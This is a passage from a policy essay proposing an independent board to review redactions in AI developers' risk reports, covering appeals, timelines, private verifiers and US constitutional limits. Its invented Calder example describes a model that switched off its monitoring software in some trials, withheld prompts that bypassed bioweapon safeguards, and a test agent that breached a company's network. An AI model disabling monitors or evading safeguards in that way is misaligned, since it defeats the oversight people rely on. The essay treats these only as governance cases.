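The developer would have to prove the harm. For a short list of extreme dangers, such as weapon designs, the third question would not apply. Making every exemption absolute would be quicker and more predictable, but it would protect a damaging test result as fully as a trivial one. After reviewing individual passages, the panel should also consider whether the redactions together mislead readers about the risk. This test is close to the standard Anthropic has proposed for public reports.

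The board would publish its reasons for every ruling and put anything secret in a closed annex for the developer and the courts. Before publishing, it would show the developer a draft so that the developer could point out any sentence that accidentally revealed secret information. The developer could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions.

Both sides could appeal. The statute should expressly let the judge read the passage in private, to avoid the difficulty that Japanese courts face. A fresh hearing, as in Canada, would protect better against a mistaken panel but would let a developer save its best arguments for court. It seems better for the judge to review the panel's reasoning on the evidence the panel had, with an exception for dangers that came to light after the ruling.

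### Three outputs, each with its own force

The board's power to obtain records would need to be its strongest. An order to produce a document should bind the developer immediately, with daily fines for refusal. Without this power, the board would have to rely on the developer's description of the document. A mistaken order would only mean that a few people bound to secrecy read a document they did not need to see.

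A voluntary board could not impose fines, but it could draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend this when a developer refuses access without a good reason. This would only partly solve the problem, because the board could announce that the developer had failed to justify a redaction but could not responsibly call for the publication of a passage it had never read.

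A ruling on a redaction needs more caution because publication cannot be undone. The Canadian arrangement fits well because the developer must restore the passage or go to court within a set time, and the passage stays hidden until the judge decides. Japan's experience suggests that an advisory opinion with a duty to reply might be enough for most passages. But a developer hiding its worst test result would be as tempted to refuse to follow the opinion as Japan's finance ministry was in the Akagi case.

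A finding about safety, such as a view that the model is too dangerous to release, should be advisory. The panel will have read only selected passages, to judge whether they should be public, and that is a poor basis for judging a whole model. Even a full assessment would be open to dispute. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and how little agreement there is on the main risks. If panel members see something alarming, they should tell a regulator that can investigate it, and the developer should have to answer their concern in writing.

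The US government's dispute with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 shows the limits of a review board. Officials cited national security when they ordered the company to cut off access to the model days after its launch. Anthropic disputed the danger and, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, said the government had shown almost none of its evidence. A review board could have decided how much of that evidence the public should see, but not whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

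### Twelve redactions in an invented report

Suppose that an invented developer, Calder, publishes a risk report on a new model on 9 March, with twelve redactions. One of them hides the number in the sentence about the monitoring software that the model switched off in some of 200 trials. Calder's index has this entry:

> Redaction 1 removes one number from the second paragraph of page 31. It is the number of trials, out of 200, in which the model switched off its monitoring software. The ground for the redaction is cybersecurity, and the claimed harm is that an attacker could use the number to judge whether the monitor is worth attacking. The supporting record, the test log, is also withheld. About 300 employees and one outside evaluator have read the full text.

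The last item helps the panel judge how secret the information really is. A reader objects to all twelve redactions on 10 March, and the panel reaches these decisions:

| No. | What the redaction hides | Calder's ground | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The number of trials in which the model switched off the monitor | Cybersecurity | Release |
| 2 | How the model switched it off | Cybersecurity | Regulator only |
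| 3 | The exact share of internal AI activity that Calder monitors | Cybersecurity | Summary: "less than half" |
| 4 | The name of the firm that ran the tests | Trade secret | Release |
| 5 | The amount of computing used in training | Trade secret | Summary: "about three times as much as for the previous model" |
| 6 | A training method that improved the model's coding | Trade secret | Keep secret |
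| 7 | Prompts that got past the model's safeguards on biological weapons | Public safety | Regulator only |
| 8 | How many staff in a survey thought the model could replace a junior researcher | Trade secret | Release |
| 9 | The name of a company whose network a test agent entered, and the flaw it used | Public safety | Regulator only |
| 10 | The names of two employees who disagreed with the report | Privacy law | Keep secret |
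| 11 | How much AI has sped up Calder's own research | Trade secret | Summary: "between 1.8 and 2 times" |
| 12 | Why Calder cancelled a planned test | Trade secret | Release |

The panel sends a passage to the regulator when an official could use it to protect someone. For example, the regulator could warn other developers whose monitoring software has the same weakness and make sure the company in redaction 9 fixes the flaw. The regulator has no comparable use for Calder's coding method or the employees' names. The report already tells readers that two employees disagreed, so the names would add little.

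The summaries need as much care as the releases. For redaction 11, Calder offered "less than 2 times", which was true but would have let readers imagine a much smaller effect. The panel chose a range that is narrow enough to be informative but doesn't reveal how Calder achieved the increase.

On 9 April the board publishes its opinion:

> Three members read the unredacted report and the test log at Calder's offices on 18 and 19 March. Calder must restore the text under redactions 1, 4, 8 and 12 and replace redactions 3, 5 and 11 with the attached summaries. It may keep the other five, but must send the text under redactions 2, 7 and 9 to the regulator within two days. Calder argued that the number in redaction 1 would help an attacker, but the report already states that the model can switch off the monitor, and the number does not show how. Readers need the number to judge Calder's claim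 that the monitor is reliable. The text under redaction 2 describes the method. Other companies use similar software, so publishing it now would expose them to attack. The board will reconsider this redaction in six months. A closed annex gives further reasons for redactions 2, 7 and 9. The members did not assess whether the model is safe. Calder may apply to the court by 19 April.

### Would forty days be fast enough?

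Calder's case takes 30 days from objection to ruling, the same time the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary, and Calder then has ten days to comply or go to court. Japan's board takes 206.5 days on average. At that pace, an objection made on 11 February 2026, the date of the Opus 4.6 report that METR reviewed, would have led to an opinion in early September. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, about four months after Opus 4.6, so the opinion would have concerned a model that many users had already replaced.

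A 30-day review is demanding but possible. METR (2026) published its review of that report on 12 March, 29 days after the date on the version it had read. In that time it assessed the whole argument as well as the redactions. But METR already knew the company, and a new panel would be slower at first. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators get from less than a week to more than 20 business days to test a model. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

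Even 40 days would be too long if the hidden passage concerned a model that the developer planned to release the following week. The board could have a seven-day procedure for such cases, limited to a few passages. The review should not delay the report, so the developer would publish the redacted version immediately and restore passages later, as applicants to the European Food Safety Authority do. A court appeal would take longer, so a developer could probably still hide a number until it no longer mattered. If the board published its reasons before the appeal, readers would at least know that independent reviewers thought the number should be public.

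### Should competing private verifiers do the work?

Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a different institution, the independent verification organization (IVO), which the FRONTIER Act has also adopted. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private experts compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. This separates the company that builds a system from those who test it and those who set the standard. Fathom argues that government alone cannot keep up with the technology and that companies cannot credibly assess themselves. Freedman and Hadfield add that a market for verification would build expertise outside the AI companies and give insurers evidence for pricing catastrophic risks.

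The idea has already entered state law. Connecticut's legislature approved a voluntary pilot in May 2026, in which companies that pass earn a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court (Fathom, 2026). At the end of August, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification sponsored by Fathom (Fathom, 2026). It has since become law, and Fathom's *Building solutions to navigate the transition to a world with AI* reports that the governor has ordered officials to implement it sooner than planned.

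Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competition would give IVOs the wrong incentives. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had government approval, as IVOs would. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could go to another. An agency that refused to give high ratings lost business at once, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away. Scholl expects IVOs to meet the government's minimum rules and then compete on speed and price. Customers might not object, because much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

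A supporter of the FRONTIER Act unintentionally strengthens his case. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to produce excellence because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But this means verifiers would compete on speed and price as well as competence. King's stronger argument is that the Commerce Department could take away the licence of a verifier that did biased or careless work. That threat depends on the department noticing such work, and a catastrophic risk that a verifier has missed may stay hidden for years.

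A regulator could assign verifiers at random so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the incentive to develop better methods, which is the main reason for having a market. The objection seems too strong, since the regulator could give more work to verifiers with better track records, who would then compete to impress the regulator instead of the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would also make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

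Scholl criticised a version in which developers opt in and gain some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, though they would still choose their verifier. Fathom also thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. So the two sides are closer than Scholl's article suggests, at least on the most dangerous models.

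There is little case for having several boards compete to rule on redactions. These disputes mostly need consistent answers, and developers would soon learn which board let them hide the most. Competition may be more useful in testing models, a young science that needs new methods. A single public board could work alongside private verifiers, which would assess models and refer any redactions they disputed to the board. Verifiers would then not have to fight their own clients over publication.

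### Leaks, scarce experts and false reassurance

Developers' first objection would be that every additional reader is a potential leak. The added risk from a small panel is modest if a company already shares the text widely among its staff, as Anthropic did when it made the redacted parts of its Opus 4.6 report available to its technical employees in general. Panel members could also face criminal penalties for leaks, as they do in Japan. A harder problem is that members would remember what they read. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several AI companies may inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. A waiting period before members could join a developer would reduce this risk but not remove it. The board could also have just one member read the few passages that describe valuable methods and report to the others in general terms.

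The people best qualified to judge these records are scarce. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), lists skills and access to information among the main problems facing the industry that checks AI systems. CNBC describes a handful of small evaluators, mostly nonprofits, with no settled source of funding. A redaction board would need far fewer experts than a system of full audits, but it would compete for the same people. It could borrow specialists from universities for a few days per case, which would suit academics who do not want to leave their research.

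A board this small would be easy to capture. In closed session, members would hear only from developers, and the experts among them might hope to work for a developer later. A special advocate could attend every closed session to argue for disclosure. A levy on developers could pay for the board, provided the legislature set the amount and no developer could withhold its share. These measures would not stop a government from disabling the board by removing its members or leaving seats empty, as the US and Mexican governments have shown.

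The board could also make people feel safer than they should. A developer whose redactions all survived review might advertise that independent experts had approved its safety report. The law could forbid this, and each opinion could state that the members had not assessed the model's safety. A deeper problem is that a safety policy may commit a company to so little that even a reader who sees every word cannot tell what the company will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

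### Can an American law force publication?

The US Constitution would limit the board's power to publish trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it destroys the secret by publishing it. Monsanto had given the EPA safety data on its pesticides. The law guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the Court held that disclosing data from those years could be a taking of property. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew then that the EPA might publish the data.

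A new law should therefore announce the rules before developers hand over their records, and should not apply to records that companies already supplied under a promise of secrecy. Even this may not be enough, because Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in exchange for its data, whereas American developers generally need no permission to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell a product as a government benefit of this kind. In 2002, a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients.

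These cases would give Calder a strong argument for keeping its coding method secret, and the panel let it do so. Its argument for keeping the number of trials secret would be much weaker, because that number has little value to a competitor. The board's test would avoid most of the constitutional difficulty if members carefully separated valuable methods from embarrassing results.

A company may also object under the First Amendment that the government is forcing it to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising than other speech. The number of trials is factual, but a risk report is not an advertisement, so a court might apply a stricter test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies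 to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects.

An order to restore a measured result is therefore legally safer than an order to state how dangerous a model is. The board can publish its opinion under its own name without making the developer endorse it. Passages that go only to the regulator raise fewer problems under either doctrine, because the information stays secret and the company makes no public statement.

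Developers could avoid the constitutional question by agreeing in advance to accept the board's rulings. A contract could require them to restore passages they had removed and to pay a penalty if they refused. But a company that signs voluntarily can also decline to renew, and it would negotiate the board's access to records already knowing what they contained.
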